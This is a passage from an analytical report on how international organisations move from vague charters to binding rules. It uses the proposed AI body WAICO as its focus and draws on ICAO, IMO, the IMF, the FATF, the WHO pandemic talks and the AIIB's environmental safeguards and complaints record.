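| Heavy polluter | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

The treaty with more members is also the deeper one. The heavy polluter cuts its emissions by only a third, but the other states benefit so much from this that they will still sign if the proposer asks them for larger cuts. On this argument, founders do not need vague wording to attract reluctant states, because they can offer those states a precise but lighter duty.

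The model has two limits that matter for safety rules. First, it assumes that a single refusal blocks the treaty for that round of bargaining. Without this assumption, the heavy polluter in the example would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from the others' cuts while making none. Gilligan admits that the assumption is a limitation, since most real treaties enter into force without every relevant state. Second, some policies work only if they are the same for everyone, and Gilligan gives the example of Europe's single currency. In AI, the detail required in incident reports could vary with the size of a country's industry, but a ban on building a certain kind of system would achieve little if it exempted a state able to build one.

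The evidence on actual agreements is mixed. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that the world trade body and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, affected trade most when they had the fewest members. The effect shrank as more countries joined, until it was no longer statistically significant. This counts against Gilligan, who cites the General Agreement as a body whose founders did not worry about the trade-off and whose members did not have to set identical tariffs. But the model does not cover trade, because states can deny the benefits of trade to outsiders. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists in a group of states' initial agreement, and expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation"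 dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the idea too simple, because depth has several dimensions and specific wording is only one of them.

Whether vague wording attracts members also depends on which states are negotiating. In a model by Kassab and Zaki, vague wording raises participation when the strength of the states' institutions is spread evenly from weak to strong, but precise wording attracts more members when most states are at a similar level. Most of WAICO's signatories are developing countries with little experience of regulating AI, so a few precise, modest duties might not have deterred many states from signing.

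When founders choose vague wording as a first step towards strict rules, the strict rules may never come. De Bruyne, Fischhendler and Haftel (2020) found in *Design and Change in Transboundary Freshwater Agreements* that most treaties on shared water stay as they were written. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue in *Hard Vs. Soft Law* that soft law can hinder hard law as well as lead to it. A government that dislikes a strict rule in one forum, for example, may point to a looser text from another. Founders who mean to tighten the rules would normally leave some sign of it, such as a date for talks on a protocol or a committee instructed to draft one.

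### How likely must strict rules be?

Founders who choose vague wording to attract more members are betting that the treaty will later become binding. Suppose they can choose between two treaties on a dangerous technology. The strict treaty attracts 6 members and prevents 6 units of harm a year for 15 years, or 90 in total. The vague treaty attracts many more members but prevents no harm for 5 years. It then becomes binding with probability p and, if it does, prevents 20 units a year for the remaining 10 years, so its expected total is 200p. The vague treaty is expected to prevent more harm only if 200p is greater than 90, or p is greater than 0.45.

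The answer changes if the danger arrives early. Suppose it arrives after T years and does permanent damage, so nothing the treaty achieves afterwards counts. The strict treaty is then worth 6T and the vague one 20p(T − 5).

| Years until the danger arrives | Strict treaty | Vague treaty | Probability of hardening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 300p | 0.40 |
| 15 | 90 | 200p | 0.45 |
| 10 | 60 | 100p | 0.60 |
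| 8 | 48 | 60p | 0.80 |
| 7 | 42 | 40p | More than 1, so vagueness cannot pay |

If the danger will arrive within a little over seven years, the strict treaty is the better choice even if the vague one is certain to harden. With unlimited time, the vague treaty is better only if p, its probability of hardening, exceeds 0.30, because 6 units is 30 per cent of 20.

Founders rarely know when the danger will arrive. If they think it has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, the break-even probability over the original 15 years rises from 0.45 to about 0.62. At 20 per cent a year, it rises to about 0.99, so vagueness is almost never worth it.

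Other assumptions matter as much. If the strict treaty has only a one-half chance of being concluded, its expected value falls to 45 and p need only exceed 0.23. If new members instead raise its yield to 12 units a year from the sixth year, it is worth 150 and p must exceed 0.75. The two treaties may also last for different lengths of time. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* describes a trade-off between agreements that are narrow, deep and long-lived and agreements that are broad, shallow and short-lived. If the vague treaty collapsed after 10 years and the strict one lasted 15, p would have to exceed 0.90.

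Founders who choose vague wording to attract members should be able to explain why the charter is likely to lead to binding commitments and why the danger is still some way off. The record of other organisations with vague charters gives a rough idea of how likely binding commitments are, and founders can improve the odds by including in the charter a timetable for drafting them.

### Joining as a signal

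States also found and join bodies to show something about themselves. Whether others can learn anything from this depends on how burdensome membership is, and for which states.

Suppose that membership of an AI safety body is worth 10 to any government, in reputation and technical help, and that members must open their laboratories to inspectors. The burden of inspection is 4 for a sincere government, since it already tests its systems carefully, and 15 for an insincere one, since the inspectors would find what it is hiding. The sincere government gains 6 by joining and the insincere one would lose 5, so only sincere governments join, and others can trust them a little more. If a fee of 3 replaced the inspections, both kinds of government would gain 7 and join, and others would learn nothing from their membership. A fee of 12 would keep both out. Membership therefore signals sincerity only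 if the burden of joining is greater for insincere governments than for sincere ones, and the value of joining lies between the two burdens.

Koremenos and colleagues apply this reasoning to entry requirements. The World Trade Organization makes applicants bring their economic rules into line with its own, and NATO requires new members to meet political and military standards. Governments that do not share the aims of these bodies would find such changes too burdensome. Koremenos and colleagues also consider a refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty a strong and clear signal. But if joining a body demands too little, other governments learn nothing from a state's membership. Guzman (2003) argues that formal treaty status, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring also make a promise more credible, because a government loses more by breaking it. Founders who leave these out are therefore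 making a weaker promise.

Joining a body that imposes no duties can still reveal a government's political alignment, because membership can harm its relations with other countries. A government that depends on the United States for chips or military protection may damage that relationship by signing an agreement in Shanghai, while Belarus probably faces no such risk. Others can therefore learn something about the dependent government's foreign policy from its signature, but little about how carefully it will regulate AI. Similarly, the training places and cooperation centres that China has promised cost it money, which shows that it wants the organisation to succeed, but not that it wants strict safety rules.

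The signalling explanation is hard to prove from vague wording alone, because sincere governments also join bodies that require little of them. Members may also come to take a body's aims seriously after joining for show. Constructivist scholars argue that institutions spread norms among their members, and Koremenos and colleagues agree that this sometimes happens. Better evidence comes from how members respond when someone proposes a small but real duty, such as publishing the name of the national office that handles AI incidents. A government that joined only for show has little reason to accept even that. It is also likely to send ambassadors to meetings rather than technical staff.

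### Filling in the details later

A vague charter postpones the bargaining over details, and some founders may expect to be in a stronger position when it resumes. Gilligan's model shows how much a state can gain from making the proposal. In an agreement among five identical states that would each otherwise emit 1 unit, the proposer emits about 0.49 and the others emit 0.25 each. In an international body, whoever writes the first draft has the equivalent power, and that is often the member with the most money, staff and expertise.

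Early choices also tend to last. Japan and Germany still have no permanent seats on the UN Security Council because they have been unable to reverse a decision other states made in 1944 and 1945. The procedures and guidelines that WAICO adopts in its first years may be similarly hard to reverse. Since no other founding member has companies near the front of the field, the first drafts on testing or model security would probably rely heavily on Chinese expertise.

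But other founders can foresee that one of them may try to dictate the details later. Koremenos and colleagues expect states that are unsure about the future to insist on vetoes or high voting thresholds. They also expect states that contribute more to ask for more control, as large economies have done through weighted voting at the International Monetary Fund. WAICO appears to give each member one vote, which is a strange choice for a founder that means to dictate the details.

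But equal votes may matter less than they seem to. Small delegations often lack the staff to write an alternative text, and members have little reason to oppose a guideline they dislike when they can interpret it loosely or leave on a year's notice. The motive can also produce strict rules, since a dominant member may want them, particularly if its own companies already meet them.

The organisation's first documents will be the best test of this explanation. It will look stronger if WAICO's guidelines closely follow existing Chinese standards and Chinese officials run the working groups. It will look weaker if Brazil or Indonesia chairs the group on testing and the final text contains something China opposed.

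## By what routes does a vague charter become binding rules?

The general aims of a vague charter can later become precise duties by four routes. Members can negotiate a further treaty or annex. An organ of the body can make rules itself. The body can attach conditions to something its members want, usually money. Finally, outsiders such as banks, courts and trading partners can penalise states that ignore its standards. Each route depends on a particular clause, which for outside enforcement is usually in a different treaty.

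### Later protocols and annexes

In a framework convention, states accept general duties and leave specific ones to later treaties, called protocols. The ozone agreements are the best-known success. The charter needs a clause on who may propose a protocol, what majority is needed to adopt it and how many ratifications bring it into force. A protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so reluctant members can stay out. An annex, by contrast, is normally part of the treaty itself, so a state that ratifies the treaty also accepts the annex.

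The World Health Organization (WHO) is now trying to finish an annex of this kind. Its members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, only the second time they had used their power to adopt such a treaty, according to *Building the Ship while Sailing* (Habibi and Phelan, 2025). Qualifications about national law and resources soften many of its duties. The negotiators could not settle how countries would share dangerous pathogens. A country that detects a new virus holds samples and genetic sequences that drug companies need, and developing countries want a guaranteed share of the resulting vaccines and medicines in return.

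Article 12 of the agreement ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025) settles part of the bargain. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would offer the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its production, at least half of it as a donation. Most of the rest is left to an annex, including which pathogens count and on what terms laboratories and companies may use them. Under Article 31, no state can sign the agreement until the WHO's assembly has adopted that annex.

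The Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex was due in May 2026, but WHO members had not finished it and extended the talks to May 2027 or a special session in 2026, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). Members have not reached agreement in nine rounds of negotiation since July 2025, although a co-chair reported considerable progress in November, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Further rounds will follow in January, February and March. The target is still May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Once members finish the annex, the agreement will still need 60 ratifications.

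The remaining disputes are about money and control. Nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the opening of the September round wanted binding contracts with manufacturers (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). African governments have proposed a "federated model", in which samples and data stay in the countries or regions where they originate, and companies sign an access agreement there as well as a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). In September, negotiators also disagreed over the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and the roles of laboratories and sequence databases (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

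Barring signature until the annex is complete gives developing countries leverage. Had the members left pathogen sharing to an optional protocol, countries with large drug industries could have ratified the main agreement and ignored the protocol. But the rule also holds up the less disputed parts, on research, supply chains and preparedness. Postponement did not make the bargaining easier either. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* argues that the main agreement's weak commitments on intellectual property and know-how are now causing problems in the annex talks.

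Members can adopt a protocol even when the charter doesn't provide for one, since states are always free to conclude another treaty. A protocol clause helps by providing a forum, a procedure and sometimes a deadline, but members still have to agree on the substance.

### Rules made by an organ

Under ordinary treaty law, a state that does nothing acquires no new duty. A charter can reverse this by giving an organ the power to make rules that bind every member that does not object in time. The charter has to specify the organ, the majority it needs, the period for objections and the effect of an objection.

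The 1944 Chicago Convention, which PacLII, a Pacific legal database, reproduces, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). States undertook to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in aviation rules, which is vague. But Article 37 also instructed the organisation to adopt standards on a list of subjects, including airworthiness, pilots' licences and air traffic control. A standard now passes through these steps:

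1. Technical bodies work on a proposal, typically for about two years before adoption, according to ICAO.
2. The ICAO Council adopts it by a two-thirds vote, which means 24 of its 36 members.
3. The other member states have about four months to disapprove. If more than half of the 193 members did so, or at least 97, the standard would fail. This had not happened in more than 70 years, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.
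4. A state that cannot comply, or prefers a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells the other states.
5. The standard applies to everyone else, usually from the November after its adoption in March.

ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in this way. The recommended practices are weaker, since states only "endeavour" to follow them.

Any state can decline an ICAO standard by letter, but declining has consequences. Other states need not recognise its certificates for aircraft and pilots if its requirements fall below the international minimum. If an aircraft falls short of a standard, its certificate must list the shortfall, and it may not fly abroad without the permission of each state it enters. The ICAO Council can also decide disputes, subject to appeal. Members must close their airspace to an airline that does not conform to a final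 decision, and a state in default loses its vote.

The system is weaker when states neither comply nor notify. A 2013 paper by the Council, ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, called the state of notification "far from satisfactory". Most states that failed to notify had no effective procedure for identifying their differences from ICAO's standards. When states did report differences, ICAO published some of the information an average of 22 months after the amendment became applicable. Silence legally counts as acceptance, but the ministry may not have read the amendment.

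Shipping treaties came to use a similar procedure, although the founding charter was weaker. The 1948 treaty that created what is now the International Maritime Organization (IMO) gave it only consultative and advisory functions. Members put stronger powers into separate treaties on particular subjects. Under the 1960 Safety of Life at Sea Convention, an amendment needed explicit acceptance from two-thirds of the parties. IMO adopted amendments to the convention six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

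In 1974 the members replaced that convention with one that counts silence as consent to technical amendments. According to the clause in i-law, a maritime law database, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. With 150 parties, 51 objections would block an amendment. Amendments generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. The tonnage test protects the states with the largest fleets, which could make a rule ineffective by ignoring it.

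The older method still applies to changes to the basic treaties, and it can take years. In 2016 ICAO's members agreed to add four seats to the Council. The change needed 128 ratifications, and the last came from Ecuador on 12 June 2026, according to ATC News' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026). The Pandemic Agreement provides for both methods.

| Change | Who adopts it | Effect of a member's silence | What stops the change for everyone |
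|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO standard | Two-thirds of the Council | Acceptance | Disapproval by more than half of member states |
| Technical amendment to the 1974 shipping safety convention | Two-thirds in IMO's safety committee | Acceptance | Objection by over a third of parties, or by parties with half of world tonnage |
| Technical annex to the Pandemic Agreement, if the parties choose the quick procedure | Consensus, or three-quarters as a last resort | Acceptance after six months | Nothing, but each party may opt out |
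| Other amendments to the Pandemic Agreement | Consensus, or three-quarters as a last resort | Refusal | Acceptance by fewer than two-thirds of parties |
| Amendment to the Chicago Convention itself | Two-thirds of the Assembly | Refusal | Ratification by too few states, with a minimum of two-thirds |

An opt-out makes members more willing to grant the power to make rules, but it also means the procedure cannot force a determined state to accept one. ICAO's standards work largely because airlines want to land in other countries. An AI body that copied the procedure could achieve much less, since developers can offer models abroad without a comparable certificate. The WAICO agreement, as Magliveras describes it, contains no such procedure.

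### Conditions on something members want

Conditionality requires a body to control something valuable and to have the authority to set terms for it. The International Monetary Fund controlled something valuable from the beginning, but its authority to set terms was in doubt for more than twenty years.

The Fund's Articles of Agreement, which governments negotiated at Bretton Woods in 1944, created a pool of currencies. A member short of dollars could buy them from the Fund with its own currency, normally up to a quarter of its quota (its subscription) in any twelve months. The Articles said a member was "entitled" to buy if it "represents" that it needs the money for payments consistent with the agreement. They did not require the member to cut spending or devalue. But the Articles' statement of purposes referred to lending under "adequate safeguards", without defining them.

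Dell (1981), in *On Being Grandmotherly*, a history of the Fund's conditions, traces the gap to a disagreement among the founders. The United States, which would supply most of the usable money, wanted the Fund to be able to question and refuse requests. Britain, with the economist John Maynard Keynes as its chief negotiator, and most other countries wanted nearly automatic access. The wording allowed each side to keep its own interpretation.

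The Fund then settled the matter through its lending practice. In 1948 its executive board concluded that the Fund could challenge a member's statement of need. In 1952 the board decided that access would depend on whether the member's policies were likely to solve its problem, and it expected repayment within three to five years. The same year the Fund introduced stand-by arrangements, which let a member draw an agreed sum over a set period. During the 1950s, largely in loans to Latin America, it began to release the money in instalments and to stop payment if the borrower missed targets, such as a ceiling on bank credit.

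The first amendment to the Articles, in force from July 1969, gave this practice a clear legal basis. It required the Fund to adopt policies on the use of its money that would establish adequate safeguards, and confirmed that the Fund could examine requests. These terms put into the treaty what the United States had failed to get stated plainly in 1944. The United States had about a third of the votes in the early years, and the other members mostly wanted to borrow dollars, so it hardly needed to win the argument about what the text meant. This supports the suspicion that a vague charter favours whichever founder will be strongest when the details are decided.

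The conditions were also uneven. Britain borrowed $1.4 billion in 1967 on much lighter terms than Latin American governments had accepted. Directors from developing countries objected, and the board reviewed its practice the following year. It agreed on more uniform treatment but left the staff considerable discretion.

A loan condition also differs from a legal duty. The Fund has avoided contractual language in stand-by arrangements, and a borrower that misses a target loses access to the next instalment without breaking a treaty. The arrangement can still be precise and closely monitored, and a government that has run out of reserves may find it more compelling than a court judgment. It stops constraining the borrower once the borrower no longer needs the money. Development banks, including the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, use similar conditions.

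### Enforcement by others

A body with no power over anyone can still produce standards that have consequences for those who ignore them. It needs a mandate to write the standards and, preferably, to publicly name those who fall short. Others impose the penalties, either because their own law refers to the standards or because they treat a bad assessment as a warning.

The G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 without a founding treaty. Its recommendations, first issued in 1990, are soft law that asks governments to make money laundering a crime and require banks to identify their customers. In June 2000 the Task Force listed 15 non-member jurisdictions, including Russia, Liechtenstein and the Bahamas, as "non-cooperative" and told its members to have their banks take special care with transactions involving them. When a listed state did not reform, the Task Force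 called for stronger countermeasures, as it did against Nauru in 2001.

Russia passed a law against money laundering in 2001, left the list in 2002 and joined the Task Force in 2003. By October 2006 the Task Force had removed all 23 jurisdictions it had listed. It has since run a "grey list" of states that have promised reforms and a blacklist of the worst cases, which has included North Korea, Iran and, since 2022, Myanmar.

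There is good evidence that the listing itself matters. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed states were more likely to make terrorist financing a crime, and attributed this largely to pressure from banks and investors. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average. The effect of listing is hard to separate from that of the weak institutions that put a country on the list, but the estimated effect is large. Listing puts less pressure on a country like North Korea, which has few foreign banking relations left to lose.

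The standards of the Codex Alimentarius ("food code") gained legal weight through a later treaty written by other negotiators. Two UN agencies set up the Codex commission in the early 1960s to write food standards, such as limits on pesticide residue, which governments could adopt or ignore. In 1995 the new World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health obliged members to base their measures on international standards where these exist, and named the Codex as the source for food. A country that follows a Codex standard is presumed to comply with trade law, while one that sets a stricter rule must justify it with a scientific risk assessment.

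The first big test concerned beef. In July 1995 the Codex commission adopted residue limits for several growth hormones by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The European Community banned meat from cattle treated with these hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the trade organisation and won in 1998, because the Community had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. In 1999 the organisation authorised the United States to impose extra tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year. The judges refused to treat Codex standards as binding in themselves, since a measure can be "based on" a standard without matching it. The trade agreement is binding, and the Codex standard determines which governments have to justify their rules.

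The new legal weight also changed how Codex members negotiate. They have more reason to contest a recommendation that could lead to a trade dispute, and in 2012 the commission approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by only 69 votes to 67. Outside enforcement can thus make existing standards more binding and new ones harder to agree on.

### What blocks hardening

Consensus voting makes binding rules harder to adopt, but a majority rule helps less than expected if members dislike using it. In April 2025 the IMO approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which included a fuel standard and a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, and planned to adopt it that October. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked it, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), and members voted to postpone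 the decision for a year.

IMO members again did not vote on the Net-Zero Framework. IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for the adjourned session but gave the day to its ordinary committee instead, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported. Most countries supported the core design, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), but a handful did not. Rather than vote, the members agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Under this outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than first planned. Carbon Brief describes the result as weaker than the earlier measures.

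IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision, arguing that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The argument deserves some weight, because IMO cannot enforce its own conventions and depends on governments to inspect ships and penalise their owners. But avoiding votes to preserve unity also gives determined opponents something close to a veto, which IMO's rules do not provide. The procedure that lets amendments take effect through silence does not help, because it starts only after adoption.

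The lack of a reporting duty is less visible, but without one, other members cannot tell which rules are failing or who is ignoring them. Amendments to IMO's treaty on seafarer training, in force since 1997, oblige governments to send information on their training and certification to IMO's safety committee, which judges whether they meet the requirements. The Pandemic Agreement provides for public periodic reports, but the mechanism that considers them must be "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations. According to Magliveras, the WAICO agreement has no reporting cycle.

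A body may have little to withhold from members that don't comply. The IMF can stop a loan and states can refuse to let a plane land, but a body that offers workshops can only refuse someone a place. Withholding benefits also puts pressure only on the members that need them, and these may not be the ones creating the danger. If WAICO made its training places conditional on safety laws, the condition would affect governments with few AI developers, but not China, which would supply the training.

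Finally, rival bodies can undercut each other. Shaffer and Pollack argue that soft law can work against hard law, and they discuss genetically modified crops in detail. The United States wanted national restrictions to rest on scientific risk assessments, as the trade organisation's rules require. The European Union favoured a more precautionary approach, supported by a biosafety protocol of 2000 that the United States never joined. Each side promoted the texts that suited it in the Codex and elsewhere. In Shaffer and Pollack's view, such conflict is most likely when powerful states disagree about who should bear the burden of a rule, and soft and hard law tend to support each other when those states agree on the aim.

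The pathogen talks face a similar problem. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and has been making bilateral deals with some African countries, which could let critical data bypass the WHO system, according to Medicines Law & Policy.

### The case for an open-ended start

Some scholars think a loose beginning can be an advantage when nobody yet knows which rules will work. *Global Experimentalist Governance* (De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel 2014) describes a process in which governments and other interested groups agree on a common problem and set broad goals. National authorities pursue the goals in their own ways and report the results. Peers compare the reports, and the participants regularly revise both the goals and the methods. In this account, imprecision is a stage in learning, and the ozone regime is the main example.

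*New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (2013), a companion article by the same three scholars, describes a less familiar case. Tuna fleets in the eastern Pacific caught tuna by encircling dolphins with nets, and killed more than 130,000 dolphins in 1986. In 1992 the fishing states signed a voluntary agreement with falling annual limits. They gave individual boats quotas, put observers on the large ones and set up a review panel that included the industry and environmental groups. Captains learned which manoeuvres released dolphins from the net, and deaths fell below 4,000 in 1993. In 1998 the governments turned the programme into a binding treaty.

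The case is encouraging, but the voluntary agreement went far beyond general aims, with numerical limits, independent observers and a panel that could identify offenders. The United States was also refusing tuna from fleets that killed too many dolphins, so not cooperating was expensive from the start. De Búrca and colleagues expect the approach to arise under three conditions: governments cannot write and enforce a complete set of rules, they do not disagree on basic principles, and they need the help of civil society.

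Parts of AI safety fit the first of these conditions quite well, because tests for dangerous capabilities go out of date quickly. According to Cullinan, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made a similar case in November, when he asked the pathogen negotiators for a working system that they could strengthen with experience. But waiting for experience is dangerous with AI. A fishing commission can count dead dolphins each year and adjust the limits, whereas a single accident with a very capable AI system might do damage that no later revision could repair. Members also learn nothing from an open-ended charter if they never report what they tried.

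## How binding did the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's safeguards become?

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which lends for projects such as roads and power plants, is the nearest precedent for WAICO. China proposed and hosts the bank, and the bank's founding treaty left it to write its own environmental and social rules later. It has since written fairly detailed rules, which borrowers must follow under the terms of their loans. But the rules do not cover what member governments do with their own money, and the bank's complaints office had not accepted any cases by May 2026.

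### From a speech to a treaty

President Xi Jinping proposed the bank in Indonesia in October 2013. Kirk (2019) notes in *China and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* that Xi took care to present it as a complement to existing lenders. Interested governments agreed on a memorandum in October 2014, and their chief negotiators met five times between November 2014 and May 2015.

AIIB's *Report on the Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015) lists the states that joined at each round of talks. The talks began in Kunming with 22 states, all Asian. The United States discouraged its allies from joining, according to China Money Network's *Canada Stalls on Rejoining China-Led Bank Amid Diplomatic Tensions* (2026). Britain, Luxembourg and Switzerland nevertheless joined at the third round, in March 2015, and France, Germany, Italy and most of the other European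 founders followed in April. Negotiators from 57 states adopted the final text on 22 May. The signing took place in Beijing on 29 June, and the bank opened in January 2016. The United States and Japan have never joined.

Brookings' *China's emerging institutional statecraft* (2017) describes a range of views on China's motives, from playing a constructive part in existing institutions to undermining and working around them. Wilson (2019), in *The evolution of China's Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, argues that China's aims shifted from "revisionist" to "status-seeking" during the negotiations. China wanted many members and international legitimacy, so in 2015 it dropped several early proposals that Western governments opposed and adopted the governance practices of existing development banks. Yang (2016), in *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and Status-Seeking*, also attributes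 the bank to China's desire for higher status.

The dates are consistent with Wilson's argument, although most of the Europeans had only a few weeks to influence the text. China also had a financial reason to accept strict standards. Members pay in only $20 billion of the bank's $100 billion of capital, so it has to borrow to lend on a large scale, and investors would probably have charged more to finance a bank with doubtful rules. It now has top credit ratings. China did keep the headquarters, enough votes to block major decisions, and a board of directors that does not sit permanently in Beijing and so supervises the staff less closely. Still, the case is evidence against the idea that founders must choose between many members and strict rules, because the late joiners were the ones asking for stricter rules.

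### One clause and the policies behind it

The treaty's main provision on safeguards is one sentence, Article 13(4), which obliges the bank to "ensure that each of its operations complies" with its own policies, including those on environmental and social impacts (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, 2015). The duty is firm, but it sets no standards of its own, so the bank could comply fully even if its policies were weak.

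The negotiators' report records an understanding that the bank's policies "should be based on international best practices" and would cover environmental and social frameworks, disclosure, procurement and debt sustainability. The negotiators also agreed that the report would be one of the bank's basic documents and would help in interpreting the Articles. In development lending in 2015, "best practices" had a fairly definite meaning despite being a loose phrase, because the World Bank and the regional development banks had published standards that anyone could compare with the new bank's policies.

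The Articles also gave the power to write policies to the Board of Directors, twelve people elected by the member governments. The Board adopts major policies by three-quarters of the members' total voting power. No parliament has to ratify them, and an outvoted member cannot opt out, although it may leave the bank on six months' notice. The Board can therefore make binding rules, but only for the bank's own operations.

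The board acted quickly, adopting an Environmental and Social Policy in 2016 as the core of a larger Environmental and Social Framework. AIIB has since published several amended versions, including those of February 2019, May 2021 and June 2024. According to AIIB (2021), the 2021 version followed a review that began in 2019 and drew on two rounds of consultation and five years of lending experience. AIIB's *Directive on the Environmental and Social Framework* (2026), which took effect in January, sets out how staff must apply the framework.

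However, only one of the AIIB's earliest loans, for a stand-alone project in Bangladesh, used the new framework. The framework allowed the bank to use another lender's rules on a joint project if they were "materially consistent" with its own. Wilson's *What Does China Want from the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank?* left open whether the bank would keep to its peers' practices once it began to finance projects alone.

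### Who has to follow the rules

A borrower, which may be a government, a public agency or a company, must follow the bank's safeguards under its loan contract. The Articles oblige the bank to follow its policies, which the board writes. Article 14 requires the terms of each loan contract to conform to the bank's operating principles, one of which is compliance with those policies.

| Who | Where the duty comes from | Who checks | What it can lose |
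|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | Article 13(4) and its own policies | Its board and its complaints office | Its reputation |
| A borrower | The loan contract | The bank's staff or a co-financier | The financing |
| A member that does not borrow | The Articles, mainly on capital payments, information and the bank's immunities | The Board of Governors, where every member has a seat | Votes, and eventually membership |

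A member that borrows nothing therefore has no duty under the AIIB's safeguards to protect rivers or resettle villagers properly. China could build a dam at home, or pay for one abroad through its state banks, without coming under any AIIB rule. By the definition used for the other bodies, the safeguards hardened only partially. The rules became precise and someone other than the borrower checks compliance, but countries took on no new duties simply by being members.

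The June 2024 amendment may slightly extend the bank's influence. It covers a new type of climate loan that supports government policies instead of a particular project. Lenders usually release such loans in return for agreed reforms, so the terms can affect a country's laws as well as individual projects, but only if its government chooses to borrow.

### China's share of the votes

China has over a quarter of all votes, according to China Money Network, and is unlikely to fall below that under the formula in Article 28. Members have one vote for each share, and each founding member has 600 extra votes. The bank also divides "basic votes", equal to 12 per cent of the total, evenly among all members.

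China would hold about 25.5 per cent of the votes if members had taken up all one million authorised shares and all 57 founders remained. The shares and the founders' extra votes would come to 1,034,200, which must be 88 per cent of the total, so the total would be about 1,175,000. China would have 297,804 votes from its shares, 600 as a founder and about 1,270 basic votes, which are divided equally among the 111 members. Its actual percentage is somewhat higher as long as some shares are unsold.

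Major decisions need three-quarters of the voting power, so China's 25.5 per cent is enough to block them. These decisions include amending the Articles, electing or removing the president, suspending a member and raising the capital. Since China can block a capital increase, other members cannot dilute its share without its consent. The suspension clause does not bar the member concerned from voting, so China could also block its own suspension. India, the second-largest shareholder, holds less than a third as many shares as China and would need allies to block any of these decisions.

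This veto extends to the safeguards, because major policies need the same three-quarters majority. China alone can block the board from tightening or loosening the environmental rules, but it cannot change them alone. Individual loans normally need only a simple majority, so China cannot veto a particular project in a board vote, but any member can refuse a project on its own territory.

### The complaints record

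People whom a project harms can rarely sue the bank, because the Articles protect it from most legal proceedings. They can instead complain to the Project-affected People's Mechanism, which began work in March 2019. It can deal with simple concerns while the bank is still assessing a project, arrange talks between the parties, or, with the board's approval, investigate whether the bank broke its Environmental and Social Policy. Normally at least two people must complain together, and they must first have raised the problem with the project's own grievance process and the bank's management, or explain why they could not.

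The bank's Project-affected People's Mechanism had received 14 complaints by the end of March 2025 and rejected all of them, according to the bank's official review, *CEIU Report on the AIIB Project-affected People’s Mechanism (PPM) Policy Review* (Toor, 2025). Six came from a single person, and three concerned projects that fell under another lender's complaints office. Two failed because the complainants had not tried other channels first. One was anonymous, one did not concern the environmental and social policy, and one was about a project the bank had dropped.

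Four of the six single-person complaints concerned the same ring road in Chennai, India, and raised problems such as inadequate compensation for land and lost electricity. If different people filed them, a joint complaint would have met the two-person rule. It might still have failed, because the complainants had not tried the other channels first. Eight of the 14 complaints, including all six from single people, did not meet that requirement. The mechanism sent several rejected complainants to the project team, and those who objected to the design of a bridge in Bangladesh later confirmed that the bank had resolved their concerns.

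Other lenders' complaint offices received 45 complaints about ten projects that the AIIB had financed or proposed to finance jointly with them, and they accepted 22. Fourteen of these went to dispute resolution, five to a compliance review and two to both, while one closed during the assessment. Accepting a complaint does not establish that a lender broke its rules. But experienced reviewers found nearly half of these complaints fit to examine, so it is unlikely that the AIIB's own record of zero is only due to harmless projects.

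The bank defends its reliance on co-financiers. According to Toor, the arrangement spares borrowers from several sets of requirements and reduces the risk that two offices will reach inconsistent findings. This argument is sensible for borrowers but weaker for the bank, because an office at the Asian Development Bank judges the Asian Development Bank's conduct, and the AIIB's staff may never have to answer for their own part. The campaign group Recourse says in *AIIB new accountability mechanism policy launches* (2026) that excluding co-financed projects rules out around half of what the AIIB funds.

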